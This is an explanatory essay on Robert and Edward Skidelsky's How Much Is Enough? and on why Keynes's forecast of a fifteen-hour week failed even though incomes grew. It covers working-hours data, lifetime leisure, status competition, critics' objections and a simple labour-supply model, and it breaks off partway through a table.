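# The Skidelskys' How Much Is Enough? and why Keynes's leisure forecast failed

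## What did Keynes forecast, and which parts came true?

*How Much Is Enough?* is a 2012 book by Robert Skidelsky, an economic historian and biographer of the British economist John Maynard Keynes, and his son Edward, a philosopher. It starts from Keynes's 1930 forecast that within a century people in rich countries would have several times the income of his day and would need to do very little work for it. The Skidelskys ask why incomes rose as Keynes predicted but the free time mostly didn't follow.

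### The 1930 essay

Keynes first tried out the forecast on Cambridge undergraduates in 1928. By the time he published it as *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the Depression had begun, and he presented the slump as growing pains. He cited history as evidence, writing that between about 2000 BC and 1700, living standards in the civilised parts of the world had risen and fallen but never by more than a factor of two. Then capital accumulated, inventions followed quickly, and living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold.

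Keynes projected the growth of capital and technical efficiency a hundred years ahead. If capital grew by 2% a year, it would multiply about sevenfold. He put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1% a year. He concluded that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, but he did not show how the growth rates combine. A modern textbook calculation gives a result within his range. With a constant population, and with capital given the usual weight of about a third, 2% and 1% combine to roughly 1.7% a year, or a little over fivefold growth in a century. Because growth compounds, a fourfold rise in a hundred years needs only about 1.4% a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1%.

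Economic growth would bring more leisure only if people reached a point where they had enough. Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because meeting them makes them superior to their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable but did not pursue the point, an omission that matters a great deal to the Skidelskys. He thought absolute needs could be fully satisfied, perhaps sooner than anyone realised, and that people might then turn their energies to non-economic purposes.

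Keynes concluded that humanity might solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years, or at least come within sight of solving it. He assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. He expected technological unemployment to be temporary, using the term for job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it.

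Keynes did not explain why a standard of living four to eight times as high should be enough. In *Keynes's Mistake*, the opening chapter of their book, Robert and Edward Skidelsky (2012) suggest he had the comfortable middle class in mind. Professionals in the 1930s earned on average just over four times as much as manual workers. Doctors earned 5.2 times as much and lawyers 7.5 times.

Late in the essay, Keynes worried that people bred to strive would not cope with idleness. He therefore proposed sharing out whatever work remained, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, because three hours a day would satisfy the "old Adam" in most people, their ingrained urge to work. Greg Jericho (2026) notes in *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time* that Keynes suggested fifteen hours would be enough to satisfy our desire to work, and did not argue that productivity would bring such a week.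 Jericho is right about the wording, but this does little to save the forecast, because if people work fifteen hours a week only to stay content, production cannot require more than that. The Skidelskys draw the work it requires as heading towards zero by 2030.

Keynes also put no firm date on the fifteen-hour week. His hundred-year horizon applied to his forecasts about the standard of life and the economic problem, and he warned in the same essay that people would have to go on honouring avarice for at least another century. Most readers have combined these claims as "fifteen hours by 2030". That seems a fair reading, though 2030 is still a little over three years away.

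### Income on schedule, hours not

The Skidelskys think Keynes forecast income well. Real income per head in the rich countries rose fourfold in the seventy years from 1930, reaching the bottom of his range thirty years early. They call this "a bit of a fluke". Keynes had assumed no major wars and no large rise in population, but there was another world war and the population of these countries grew by about a third. He had also underestimated productivity growth, which offset those errors. A fourfold rise in seventy years is 2.0% a year, close to the rate needed for an eightfold rise over a century.

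National figures also fit Keynes's growth forecast. For Britain, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts real GDP per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level. The American economist Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found US output per person on track for an eightfold rise by 2029, the top of Keynes's range. British productivity growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, but by less than statisticians had believed. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explains that the Office for National Statistics had been increasingly overestimating the hours people worked. Its new method shows output per hour growing by 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019, compared with 0.7% under the old method. It also shows growth of 2.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

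Output per person is a mean, however, and a few very high incomes can pull a mean well above what most people get. The Skidelskys note that in 2011 the mean British income was £27,000 and the median £21,500. Friedman took the growth in median American family income from 1947 to 2012, extended it to a hundred years, and got a multiple of just over three and a half, which is below Keynes's range.

Keynes's forecast was plainly wrong about working hours. People in the industrial world worked roughly fifty hours a week in 1930 and about forty when the Skidelskys wrote. Projecting the trend to 2030 might give thirty-five. In Friedman's American figures, the average full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and the average week was down to just under 39 by 1970. The decline then stopped, with the average week at 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012. Friedman considers Keynes's forecast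 roughly consistent with the century before it, which seems generous, since another fall of 22 hours would have left a 25-hour week rather than the 15 hours Keynes predicted.

Recent official data show little change in working hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives an average American private-sector week of 34.4 hours in November 2026, a payroll measure that isn't directly comparable with Friedman's series. In the European Union, the average week fell from 36.9 hours in 2015 to 35.9 in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Average work week nearly 36 hours in the EU in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the EU would take about two more centuries to reach Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

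Keynes also suggested, without quite predicting it, that people might use their leisure to live "wisely and agreeably and well". The Skidelskys think it is too early to judge. People still use most of their time off to recover from work, so how they spend it now is a poor guide to what they would do with much more.

### What the averages hide

Working hours differ a good deal between countries. The Skidelskys say the Dutch have come closest to Keynes's ideal. The Skidelskys' figures for 2011 appear below beside the OECD's series for total employment, reprinted in the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026).

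| | Hours a year, 2011 (Skidelskys) | Income per head, 2011 (Skidelskys) | Hours a year, 2010 (JILPT) | Hours a year, 2024 (JILPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,400 | $42,000 | 1,437 | 1,445 |
| Britain | 1,650 | $36,000 | 1,492 | 1,512 |
| United States | 1,800 | $48,000 | 1,810 | 1,796 |

The book's figure for British working hours is well above the OECD's. The Skidelskys place Britain nearer to America than to "old Europe", but on the OECD's numbers it is much nearer to the Netherlands. Neither ranking deserves much trust, because the series is meant for tracking one country over time, and JILPT warns against using it to compare levels between countries in a given year. British hours may be lower still if the overestimate that Taylor describes affected these figures.

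Trends are safer to compare, and they do not quite fit the Skidelskys' statement that hours have flattened in all countries since the 1980s. Annual hours in Japan fell from 2,093 in 1985 to 1,617 in 2024. In Germany they fell from 1,529 in 1995 to 1,331 in 2024, the lowest level in the OECD series that year. Even so, German hours remain far above the 780 a year that a fifteen-hour week would amount to.

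Within each country, people at the top of society worked less than those at the bottom in Keynes's day, but this pattern has since reversed. The Skidelskys write that many low-paid workers now get fewer hours than they want, while many of the rich work more than they need to. Time diaries that Crafts reports for British men aged 20 to 59 support the claim of a reversal. Between 1974 and 2014, the paid work of less educated men fell from 356 to 318 minutes a day, averaged over the whole week, while that of highly educated men rose from 320 to 332.

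Figures per worker also don't show changes in who works. About 25% of American women had jobs in 1930 and about 70% when the Skidelskys wrote, so a couple could be doing more paid hours than their grandparents did even though each job took fewer hours a week. Despite household machines, household work in Britain took half an hour a day more than in 1961. Commuting has also grown. However, statutory paid holidays in Europe rose from one week to four, which weekly figures don't capture.

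### What a fifteen-hour week would buy

By a rough calculation, people could have worked Keynes's fifteen-hour week and still earned more than in 1930. If income per head is 5 times its 1930 level, the working week has fallen from fifty hours to forty (0.8 of its 1930 length), and the share of people in work has not changed, then output per hour is 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 times its 1930 level. A fifteen-hour week is 0.3 of the 1930 week, so it would bring in 0.3 × 6.25, or about 1.9 times the 1930 income. The same calculation with Crafts's annual figures for Britain gives about 2.2 times.

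That is roughly double the living standard of 1930 for less than a third of the work, but it is less than half of today's income and well short of Keynes's fourfold minimum. For people to earn four times as much and work fifteen hours a week, output per hour would have had to rise about thirteenfold. For them to earn eight times as much, it would have had to rise about twenty-sevenfold. Incomes rose as Keynes forecast partly because people kept working more than fifteen hours a week.

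All this assumes that an hour of work produces as much in a short week as in a long one. It might produce more, because people would be less tired. But it might also produce less, because employers would have fewer hours over which to recover the cost of training each worker.

### Leisure counted over a lifetime

The usual verdict is that Keynes was right about income and wrong about leisure. Crafts accepts this for the working week. British men's paid work fell by a little over a quarter, from an average of 2,500 hours a year in 1931 to 1,840 in 2011, but Keynes's figure implies 780. Crafts then considers hours over a whole lifetime.

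The method takes a man aged 20 and works out how many waking hours lie ahead of him and how many of those he will spend in paid work. With eight hours of sleep a night, a year has 5,844 waking hours, so:

leisure and home production = 5,844 × L − (L − R) × H

Here L is the number of years he can expect to live, R is his expected years of retirement and H is his annual hours of paid work. Home production means unpaid work such as cooking and cleaning. To estimate R, Crafts calculates the chance, for each age from 50 to 89, that the man survives to that age, is still in the labour force and then retires. Crafts then weights the years the man would have left at each age by that chance.

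In 1931, L was 47.1 years and R was 4.66 years, which gives 169,152 hours of leisure and home production. By 2011, L was 59.4 years and R was 16.37 years, and the total had risen 58% to 267,959 hours.

Keynes did not forecast lifetime leisure, so Crafts constructs a forecast for him by assuming a fifteen-hour week, universal retirement at 65 and the modest gains in longevity that demographers expected in the 1930s. These assumptions imply a 53% increase in lifetime leisure, which turned out to be too low.

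The increase in leisure is real, but it comes mostly from longer lives. If the man of 2011 had his actual lifespan and retirement but worked a 780-hour year, the same formula would give a rise of about 85%. Of the actual increase, 69% falls in retirement. Leisure before retirement rose 21%, and more than half of that gain is holidays. The 1931 baseline also assumes that death and retirement rates would stay at that year's levels, which they did not. Crafts's alternative estimate, which follows each generation through its life, shows expected retirement growing by about eight years rather than nearly twelve.

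Combining leisure with housework also makes the outcome look better than it was. Men now do an estimated 44,496 hours of housework over a lifetime, up from 12,183 in 1931, although the 1931 figure is an educated guess. Leisure alone, meaning all the time left after sleep, paid work and housework, rose by 42%, compared with 56.5% in the forecast that Crafts builds for Keynes. The study covers only men, so it reflects the largest change in paid work since 1930, the entry of married women, only through the extra housework their husbands do.

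AIER, an American economics institute, argues that counting from age 20 understates the gain in leisure, because people used to start work much younger. Young people now spend more years in education, which the Skidelskys count as leisure if it prepares them for a good life and as work if it is job training. They think most of it is now job training.

The Skidelskys agree that retirement is leisure, but they think it a mistake to save up so much free time for old age, when people may enjoy it less and have done little to prepare for it. Their claim that British men in 1948 worked until 65 and died two years later is shaky, because it seems to use life expectancy at birth. A man who had reached 65 in 1931 could already expect to live another 11.4 years.

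Crafts answers them with British survey data from 2011–15. People aged 70 rated their life satisfaction at 7.85 out of 10 on average, and people aged 85 at 7.7, both higher than at any working age. This is good evidence that older people can enjoy their time, but it doesn't rule out that a parent of 35 would gladly have taken some of those hours earlier. Late leisure is also unevenly shared. In 2011, a 20-year-old man with no qualifications could expect 13.7 years of retirement, compared with 19.2 for a graduate, and about one 20-year-old man in eight would die before 65.

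Retirement may partly explain why the working week stayed long. A man retiring at 65 in 2011 needed about 1.6 times as much in savings as his 1931 counterpart to maintain the same level of spending for the rest of his life, and the obvious way to save that much was to keep working full hours in middle age. Crafts offers this as a plausible explanation but does not test it.

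## Why, according to the Skidelskys, did people go on working?

Longer retirements made up some of the missing leisure, but the working week stayed far above fifteen hours. The Skidelskys trace Keynes's error to his assumptions about what people want. He thought that each extra pound of income gives a little less satisfaction than the one before. As pay rises, people should eventually value another hour off more than another hour's earnings, and cut their hours until the two are worth the same to them. In *Keynes's Mistake*, the Skidelskys object that Keynes failed to distinguish needs from wants and used the two words interchangeably. They define needs as the objective requirements of a good and comfortable life, which are finite, whereas wants exist only in the mind and can expand without limit. Growth therefore has no natural stopping point and will end only if people choose not to want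 more than they need.

The charge is a little unfair to Keynes, whose distinction between absolute and relative needs makes much of the same point. The Skidelskys suppose he thought relative needs too minor to discuss at length, because households in his day spent most of their money on food, shelter, clothing and heating. Today, they say, even the poor spend most of theirs on things that are not strictly necessary but confer status. They give no figures for this strong claim. A washing machine, for example, isn't strictly necessary, but most people would want one even if it gave them no status.

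The Skidelskys guess that by "enough" Keynes meant a 1930s professional's income, which fits the views of people he knew. His teacher, the economist Alfred Marshall, thought £500 a year was enough for a thinking man, and Virginia Woolf named the same sum for a writer. On this view, how much is enough depends on a person's role in society, so incomes need not be equal. The Skidelskys think Keynes expected the rich, who were closest to having enough, to cut their hours fastest, which would have let the poor catch up. Instead, the rich worked more and pulled further ahead.

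The Skidelskys consider three explanations: people enjoy work, they have no choice, or they always want more. They think enjoyment explains a little and compulsion a lot, but that neither is sufficient without insatiability, a continuing craving for more than one has.

### Do people work because they like it?

Those who stress enjoyment say work used to be brutal and dull but has become interesting, especially in the professions. This would explain why well-paid people often work the longest hours. Work also provides company. In *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection of economists' responses to the essay, Pecchi and Piga quote the labour economist Richard Freeman's estimate that 40 to 60% of American workers have dated someone from their office. Some people may also fear having nothing to do.

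The Skidelskys accept that work has always had its satisfactions but doubt that these have grown much. There are more vocational jobs, such as teaching, but much other work has become routine, as in supermarkets and call centres. High earners may be working longer because their incomes have become less secure.

The Skidelskys' main evidence is a "recent" survey in which 51% of workers wanted shorter hours and 12% wanted longer ones. The figures match a 1998 survey of more than 30,000 people in fifteen EU countries and Norway, so they were fourteen years old when the book came out. Fagan, Warren and McAllister (2001), in *Gender, employment and working time preferences in Europe*, found that 51% of people in work wanted fewer hours and 37% wanted the same, which leaves 12% who wanted more. Bielenski, Bosch and Wagner (2002), in *Working time preferences in sixteen European countries*, used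 the same survey and found that 50% wanted fewer hours and 11% wanted more. The Skidelskys also cite American figures, which show a smaller gap, with 37% wanting shorter hours and 21% wanting longer ones.

European workers wanted a shorter week, but one still much longer than the fifteen hours Keynes forecast. Bielenski and colleagues put the average preferred week at 34.5 hours, compared with an actual 39. Only 4% of employed men and 11% of employed women wanted to work less than twenty hours. In Fagan and colleagues' tables, 84% of workers agreed at least partly that they worked mainly because they liked their job, and 86% that they worked mainly for the money, since people could agree with both.

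The Skidelskys add that people gave these answers knowing that shorter hours might mean lower pay. But the survey collected little about how much pay they would give up, which matters most here. Fagan and colleagues also point out that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, so someone used to a 25-hour week might not want to go back to 35. The survey supports the Skidelskys' view that enjoyment isn't what keeps people at work for 39 hours a week, though enjoyment may partly explain why so few want to work only 15.

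### Do people work because they have to?

The argument from compulsion, originally Marxist, is that employers control the labour market, so they can pay workers less than their work is worth and keep much of the gain from higher productivity. In the mid-twentieth century, strong unions pushed up wages, and governments used taxes to redistribute income. Both trends reversed in the 1980s, around when working hours stopped falling. In 1970 the head of a top American company earned less than 30 times as much as the average worker, and by the time of the book 263 times as much. Many low-paid service workers in Britain and the United States had to work longer to escape poverty.

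The Skidelskys also draw on the sociologist Juliet Schor's *The Overworked American* to explain why employers prefer long hours. Employers pay some costs, such as training and health insurance, per employee rather than per hour. Suppose these costs come to $10,000 a year per employee, and a firm needs 60,000 hours of work a year. Thirty people working 2,000 hours each would cost it $300,000 on top of wages, while forty people working 1,500 hours each would cost $400,000, so the firm hires thirty. Schor thinks this splits the workforce into full-time staff who work more than they would like and a fringe of part-timers and unemployed people who work less than they would like.

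The Skidelskys concede that median incomes have lagged behind average incomes since the 1980s, and that this alone would explain "a large part" of the failure of hours to fall since then. If so, there is much less left to explain by insatiability. But the dates don't fit perfectly, because in Benjamin Friedman's figures the American working week had already stopped getting shorter by about 1970.

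The 1998 survey partly supports the argument from compulsion. Among male manual workers, 42% wanted fewer hours and 15% wanted more, while among male non-manual managers the figures were 69% and 4%. People in financial difficulty were especially likely to want longer hours, as one would expect if low pay keeps people at work. But low pay doesn't explain the hours of the managers, who could best afford to work less and mostly said they would like to. Employers can't be the full explanation either, because the self-employed worked 48.2 hours and wanted 38.4, a much bigger gap than among employees. Bielenski and colleagues attribute this to competition.

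Schor also argues that people buy so much partly because nobody offers them the choice of working less and having less, and that in time they come to want what they get. The Skidelskys reply that advertisers can shape desires but cannot create them from nothing, so human nature must contain something for advertising to work on. That is a good answer to Marxists who treat consumers as puppets, but a weaker one to Schor. If employers don't offer a shorter week at lower pay, people may go on working and spending even if nobody has planted a desire in them.

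### Why might people never have enough?

The Skidelskys describe several ways in which people's wants could exceed any income. One is boredom. The economist Tibor Scitovsky argued in *The Joyless Economy* (1976) that comfort leaves people restless. Once they have satisfied their needs, they look for novelty, the novelty wears off, and they need money for the next thing.

Another reason is scarcity that growth cannot remove. The economist Roy Harrod, a disciple of Keynes, called some goods "oligarchic" because only a rich minority can ever have them. Fred Hirsch later renamed them positional goods, since access depends on how rich a person is relative to others. Some are physically scarce, such as Old Master paintings. Others are socially scarce, such as an unspoilt resort, which is spoilt once everyone can afford to go there. Harrod's examples include great houses that need servants, because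 fewer people will be available to serve as wealth is shared more equally. If everyone's income doubles, rich people bid up the price of the paintings. And as basic goods take a smaller share of household budgets, people have more left over for the bidding.

Someone who wants a painting only for the pleasure of looking at it, not to impress anyone, still has to outbid everyone else who wants it. If everyone worked fewer hours and all incomes fell in the same proportion, the same person would get the painting. But someone who cut their hours alone would be less able to compete for it.

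The American economist Gary Becker counted the earnings people give up as part of the cost of leisure. A three-hour evening at the theatre with a £30 ticket costs £60 for someone who could have been earning £10 an hour, and £150 for someone who could have been earning £40. Higher pay lets people afford more time off (the income effect), but it also makes each free hour cost more, which gives them a reason to work more (the substitution effect). Becker's reasoning doesn't establish which effect is stronger, so it gives no general reason to expect working hours to fall as wealth grows.

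The Skidelskys list as a cause of insatiability Becker's argument that as wages rise, people lose more pay for each hour of leisure. This seems wrong, because the argument works only if people already want more. A person who had enough would not care how much pay he lost by going to the theatre, since he would have no use for the money.

The Swedish economist Staffan Linder built on Becker in *The Harried Leisure Class*. If time off is expensive, people will try to get more out of each hour of it by buying equipment. A day at the seaside comes to require windbreaks, wetsuits and surfboards. Linder was mainly interested in how this affects leisure. The Skidelskys extend the argument to working hours, since people have to earn the money for the gear.

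### The status race

None of these mechanisms depends on people comparing what they have with what others have, and the Skidelskys think such comparison is the main social source of insatiability. They distinguish three kinds of status goods:

- **Bandwagon goods** are things people want because others already have them, such as the trainers that all of a child's classmates are wearing.
- **Snob goods** are things people want because others don't have them. The Skidelskys suggest obscure bands and cult films. Once a snob good becomes popular it turns into a bandwagon good, and the snobs move on.
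- **Veblen goods**, after the economist Thorstein Veblen, are things people want because they are expensive and everyone knows it. In a joke the Skidelskys retell, a newly rich Russian says his tie cost a thousand dollars. "Bad luck," says his friend, whose own tie cost two thousand.

Some rich people compete not over goods but over money itself, which the oil magnate H. L. Hunt called "just a way of keeping score".

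High status is scarce by definition, so one person's gain is another's loss, and competing for it can lengthen everyone's hours. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each earn £20 an hour and work 30 hours a week, so each has £600 to spend. Either could work 40 hours and spend £800. Outspending the other adds 8 points to a person's score, being outspent subtracts 8, and losing ten hours of free time subtracts 5, after allowing for any pleasure in the extra purchases. Each cell gives Anna's score and then Ben's.

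| | Ben works 30 hours | Ben works 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anna works 30 hours | 0, 0 | −8, +3 |
| Anna works 40 hours | +3, −8 | −5, −5 |

If Ben works 30 hours, Anna does better by working 40, because she scores 3 instead of 0. If Ben works 40, she still does better by working 40, because she loses 5 instead of 8. Ben's position is the same, so both end up working 40 hours. They are still level, but each is 5 points worse off than if both had worked 30. Both would prefer the shorter week, but neither will choose it alone. This could be why so many managers in the 1998 survey wanted fewer hours and didn't take them, though Schor's explanation would also fit.

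The Skidelskys say there is no reason why this escalation of income should ever end, but working hours do stop rising at some point. If the free time lost by going from 40 hours to 50 is worth more than 8 points to Anna and to Ben, both will stop at 40. After that, they can keep outspending each other only if their hourly pay rises. So a status race could explain hours that stay flat while incomes grow, which is roughly what happened.

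Competition for status could also have given people a reason to work less. In Keynes's day, the aristocracy did no paid work, and being free of it was a sign of high rank. The Skidelskys therefore need to explain why people came to compete through money.

### How capitalism inflames wants

The Skidelskys argue that insatiability is part of human nature, but that custom and religion restrained it until capitalism released it. They describe four ways capitalism makes it worse.

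Firms compete for new markets, and one way they find them is by using advertising to tell people that their lives are second-rate unless they buy more. The Skidelskys quote a former director of General Motors' research laboratory, who called advertising the "organized creation of dissatisfaction".

Capitalism also widens status competition. Alexis de Tocqueville noticed in the nineteenth century that Americans chased money harder than Europeans. He thought the lower classes in Europe had no hope of getting rich and the upper classes found the subject vulgar, whereas American workers believed they could make a fortune. The Skidelskys think the American mix of social equality and unequal incomes has since spread, so everyone now competes with everyone else. In a Vienna lecture with the same title as the book, *How Much Is Enough?*, Skidelsky (2013) added that people used to compare themselves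 only with their own class in their own area. Mobility, mass advertising and globalization have made that group far larger.

Free-market thinkers have been hostile to the idea of "enough". Adam Smith wrote that people almost always want some improvement in their situation. For a long time, the Skidelskys say, customary ideas of gracious living restrained this desire. A banker would buy a country estate as soon as he could and retire to it. A banker today may still buy the estate, but he keeps following the markets from there.

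Finally, capitalism puts a price on more and more things. Once people valued land in money, they could automatically compare estates that had been hard to compare before. Parents and students increasingly see education as an investment in earning power. The Skidelskys also think that constant pricing encourages people to love money for its own sake, above all financial traders, who don't need to know anything about the goods behind their deals.

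### The problem of timing

The Skidelskys decline to rank these sources of insatiability. They write that it is enough to see that insatiability carried too far leads away from the good life. That is reasonable in a moral argument, but they also set out to explain why hours failed to fall, and that requires judging how much each source mattered. Robert Skidelsky did rank some explanations in an interview with Joel Suss, a blog editor at the London School of Economics. He called love of work and fear of leisure "spurious" explanations, greed a more serious one, and the way capitalism inflames greed more serious still. He then added the power of employers and the inequality that results when nothing checks that power.

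An inborn craving cannot by itself explain the history of working hours, because the trend in hours changed during the twentieth century while human nature stayed the same. Pecchi and Piga report that annual hours per worker in Europe and the United States fell by almost 30% between 1870 and 1930, and that the decline slowed sharply after the Second World War. Robert Skidelsky himself raised a version of this objection in Vienna, asking why people who crave novelty so much went for thousands of years with hardly any material improvement. He thought people had become insatiable by comparing themselves with others only in "the last fifty years", as the groups they compared themselves with grew.

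The inflaming forces must therefore explain the timing, and some of them are too old to do so easily. Smith was writing in the eighteenth century. Tocqueville described Americans as unusually keen on money in the 1830s, but Friedman's figures show that their working week shrank by about a third over the next hundred years. A broad contest for wealth did not stop hours from falling for a century in the country where Tocqueville found it strongest. The Skidelskys could reply that the forces had to pass some threshold, or that people began with such exhausting hours that they wanted shorter ones whatever their neighbours were doing. Neither reply is absurd, but *Keynes's Mistake* doesn't develop either.

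They also give more than one date for the change. Their phrase "the last fifty years" would put it in the 1960s. But the blogger Winton Bates (2012), reviewing the book, reports that it blames the turn to free markets under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. In a New York talk, *How Much is Enough?* (Skidelsky and Skidelsky, 2012), Robert pointed out that hours stopped falling in the 1980s, just as inequality began to rise. The later date fits the book's account of working hours better, but pay and bargaining power changed then at least as much as what people wanted.

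Of the Skidelskys' explanations, inequality has the best evidence. They cite Freeman's finding that countries with wider pay gaps tend to have longer hours, and that people work harder in occupations where pay varies more. The evidence for advertising and global brands is weaker, because these reached Germany and Japan too, yet annual hours in both countries kept falling long after the 1980s.

But inequality could lengthen hours in two ways. It can leave ordinary workers too poor to work less, which is the argument from compulsion, or it can raise the reward for getting ahead, which is closer to the status race. A correlation between pay gaps and hours can't distinguish between the two. However, the best paid also work long hours, and having gained from inequality, they don't do so for lack of money. Competition for rank and reward more plausibly explains their hours, while lagging pay more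 plausibly explains those of the workers below them.

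## What did reviewers and economists object to?

The Skidelskys wanted to shorten working hours as well as explain them. They argue that a good life consists of seven basic goods: health, security, respect, personality, harmony with nature, friendship and leisure. Personality here means the ability to form and carry out one's own plan of life, and leisure means activity done for its own sake. According to a favourable review by BIEN, an international network on basic income, they count a good as basic only if it belongs to the good life everywhere, is good in itself, is not part of some other good, and is so important that anyone without it suffers serious harm.

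The Skidelskys' main proposals are an unconditional basic income, a progressive consumption tax (one that takes a larger share from people who spend more) and curbs on advertising, whose cost firms could no longer deduct from taxable profits. In *Enough is enough of the age of consumption*, Skidelsky (2012) also wants governments to gradually lower the maximum working hours in most occupations and guarantee a job with those hours to anyone who wants one. Critics say a basic income would discourage work, but he considers that its merit in a rich society.

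Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, called the book a "wake-up call", according to the University of Exeter's *Obsession with wealth explored in new book* (2012). The journalist Peter Geoghegan found its case cogent but saw no political plan for carrying it out. Ian Sinclair, reviewing it from the left, thought the policies read like an afterthought. The libertarian economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Enough Folly is Enough*, dismissed the whole programme as "sheer raving folly". Bates largely shared the Skidelskys' idea of the good life and objected only to governments promoting it.

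### Could people afford the leisure?

Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, reviewed the book for the New York Times, and Business Standard also published the review as *Working 9 to 12* (2012). He agrees that people could live at the 1930 standard by working far fewer hours, but says they want to live better than that. He argues that on twenty hours' pay most people couldn't afford foreign travel, restaurants and video games, and would soon be bored without them. They would "brawl, steal, overeat, drink and sleep late". He adds that workers would learn skills more slowly, and that soldiers and police officers would be on duty for half as long.

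*Leisure Time*, a letter to the editor by Skidelsky and Skidelsky, replied to Posner that most Europeans work less than Americans, yet the French, Germans and Dutch don't live noticeably more shabbily than people in Chicago. The Skidelskys doubted that Posner knew what Americans want, since 50 million Americans live in poverty and all Americans face a barrage of advertising. In any case, they wrote that their book is about what is worth wanting, and that the best leisure engages people's faculties, which takes some consumption but not an endless amount.

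The European example only partly supports the Skidelskys. Freeman reports in *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?* that employed Americans worked 30% more hours a year than employed people in France and Germany. The European working year was therefore about 23% shorter, whereas Posner was discussing a 50% cut. American output per head was also 30 to 40% higher, so Europeans did give up income.

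But Posner's own figures weaken his claim about poverty. He says American output per head had risen almost sixfold since 1930, so halving it would still leave people with nearly three times what they had then, when many already went to the cinema and to baseball games. His argument about public services is stronger. If police officers worked half as long, keeping the same number on duty would take twice as many officers, and the extra ones would have to come from a workforce in which everyone else was also working half as long.

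Posner also complains that the book suggests little to do with the free time beyond football in the park, making furniture and playing the guitar with friends. It is unclear whether most people would be content with these. In Vienna, Skidelsky conceded that people need educating for leisure and that retirees often struggle to fill their time, but he thought fear of unemployment did far more than fear of leisure to keep people at work.

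### Who decides what a good life is?

The Skidelskys can fairly answer a critic who appeals to popular taste by asking what is worth wanting. But they also propose taxes and limits on working hours that would apply to people with other ideas of a good life, so they have to defend their list of basic goods. Jan Ott, in *Good Question, Nice Answer, but Why Without Happiness?*, accepts its items but thinks such lists are always somewhat arbitrary and can easily lead to paternalism. He would add happiness, meaning people's appreciation of their own lives, because people judge it for themselves.

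The Skidelskys had considered happiness as a measure and rejected it. Ott reports that they think people rate their happiness by different standards, so the scores aren't comparable, and that average scores show no clear relation to important social changes. They also think happiness can be morally dubious, since some people are happy because they are indifferent to others' suffering. The philosopher Gary Gutting, reviewing the book for the Catholic magazine Commonweal, sets out a further argument based on the Easterlin paradox, the finding that rising living standards in rich countries have no lasting effect on happiness. Either the finding is right and efforts to raise living standards are futile, or it is wrong and the surveys behind it can't be trusted. Above all, the Skidelskys deny that a pleasant feeling, "a buzz or a tingle", could be the aim of all human effort. They want people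 to have *reason* to be happy, which means having health, friendship and the other basic goods.

Ott replies that differences in living conditions explain differences in average happiness between countries quite well, which would be odd if the scores weren't comparable. He accepts that happiness can be immoral, but sees this as a reason to treat it critically rather than leave it out. He also thinks happiness meets the Skidelskys' own criteria, since people everywhere value it and function badly without it. He concedes that many people take a positive attitude to their lives whatever happens, so a decent score can coexist with serious problems, which is a good reason not to rely on happiness alone.

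The Easterlin argument is weaker than it looks. If extra income doesn't make people in rich countries happier, someone who cares only about happiness could also recommend shorter hours, as the Skidelskys do. Gutting asks readers to imagine a device that lets them achieve everything they hope for but stops them enjoying any of it. Few people would call that a good life, so happiness seems to belong on the list of basic goods, even if it can't replace the others. Edward Skidelsky later took a similar position in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* (2014), arguing that people can be wrong about their own happiness but are probably reliable in general, and that surveys can refine our other ways of judging who is happy but not replace them.

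Adding happiness would reduce the paternalism less than Ott hopes, because someone who was happy working seventy hours a week would still have to pay the consumption tax. The Skidelskys call their approach "non-coercive paternalism" because it relies on incentives rather than commands. Bates answers that people who reject their view of the good life would still have to pay the taxes. He is right, and a legal limit on hours is a command. A basic income is different because it doesn't require anyone to work less. Ott praises it for this reason, as a way for people to leave the rat race if they want to.

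In their defence, the Skidelskys point out that Western governments already restrict drugs and alcohol and use taxes to encourage home ownership. In an LSE interview, Robert added that people in most times and places have agreed about the basic goods more than we now suppose. Gutting replies that discouraging a few harms is very different from having the state promote a whole view of how to live. He also calls the programme utopian, since voters would pass it only if they had already given up wanting more. He would rely on liberal education instead. De Jasay similarly argues that if people saw that a life of less work was better, some individuals would already be moving towards it, and he sees no sign of this.

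Both overlook competition for status. A voter caught up in it could sensibly support a limit on everyone's working hours while wanting money as much as ever.

### When does higher pay shorten the week?

The economists object more to Keynes's forecast than to the book's ideas about the good life. Keynes expected the income effect of higher pay (people can afford more time off) to outweigh the substitution effect (each hour off means giving up more pay). He relied on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra pound brings less satisfaction than the last, but this isn't enough to make hours fall.

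A simple model shows why. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

c^(1−s)/(1−s) − h^(1+1/f)/(1+1/f)

The first term is the satisfaction from consumption, c, and the second is the burden of working h hours. The number s measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and f measures how readily people change their hours when pay changes but the value they put on an extra pound does not. (When s is exactly 1, the first term becomes the logarithm of c.)

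An extra hour earns the hourly wage, w, and each pound of it is worth c^(−s). People add hours until this gain equals the burden of the last hour:

w × c^(−s) = h^(1/f)

If they live on their pay and spend all of it, then c = wh. Substituting this in and solving for h shows that hours are proportional to

w^((1−s)/(s+1/f))

When s is 1, the exponent is zero and hours stay the same however much pay rises. If pay doubles, the value of an extra pound halves, so an hour's work is worth the same as before. Hours fall only if s is greater than 1, meaning that doubling consumption must more than halve the value of an extra pound. The table sets f at 1 and starts from a fifty-hour week. Hourly pay then rises 6.25 times, the increase the earlier rough calculation gave for output per hour since 1930.

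| s | Value of an extra pound after consumption doubles | Elasticity of hours | New working week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of its former value | +0.33 | 92 hours |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50 hours |
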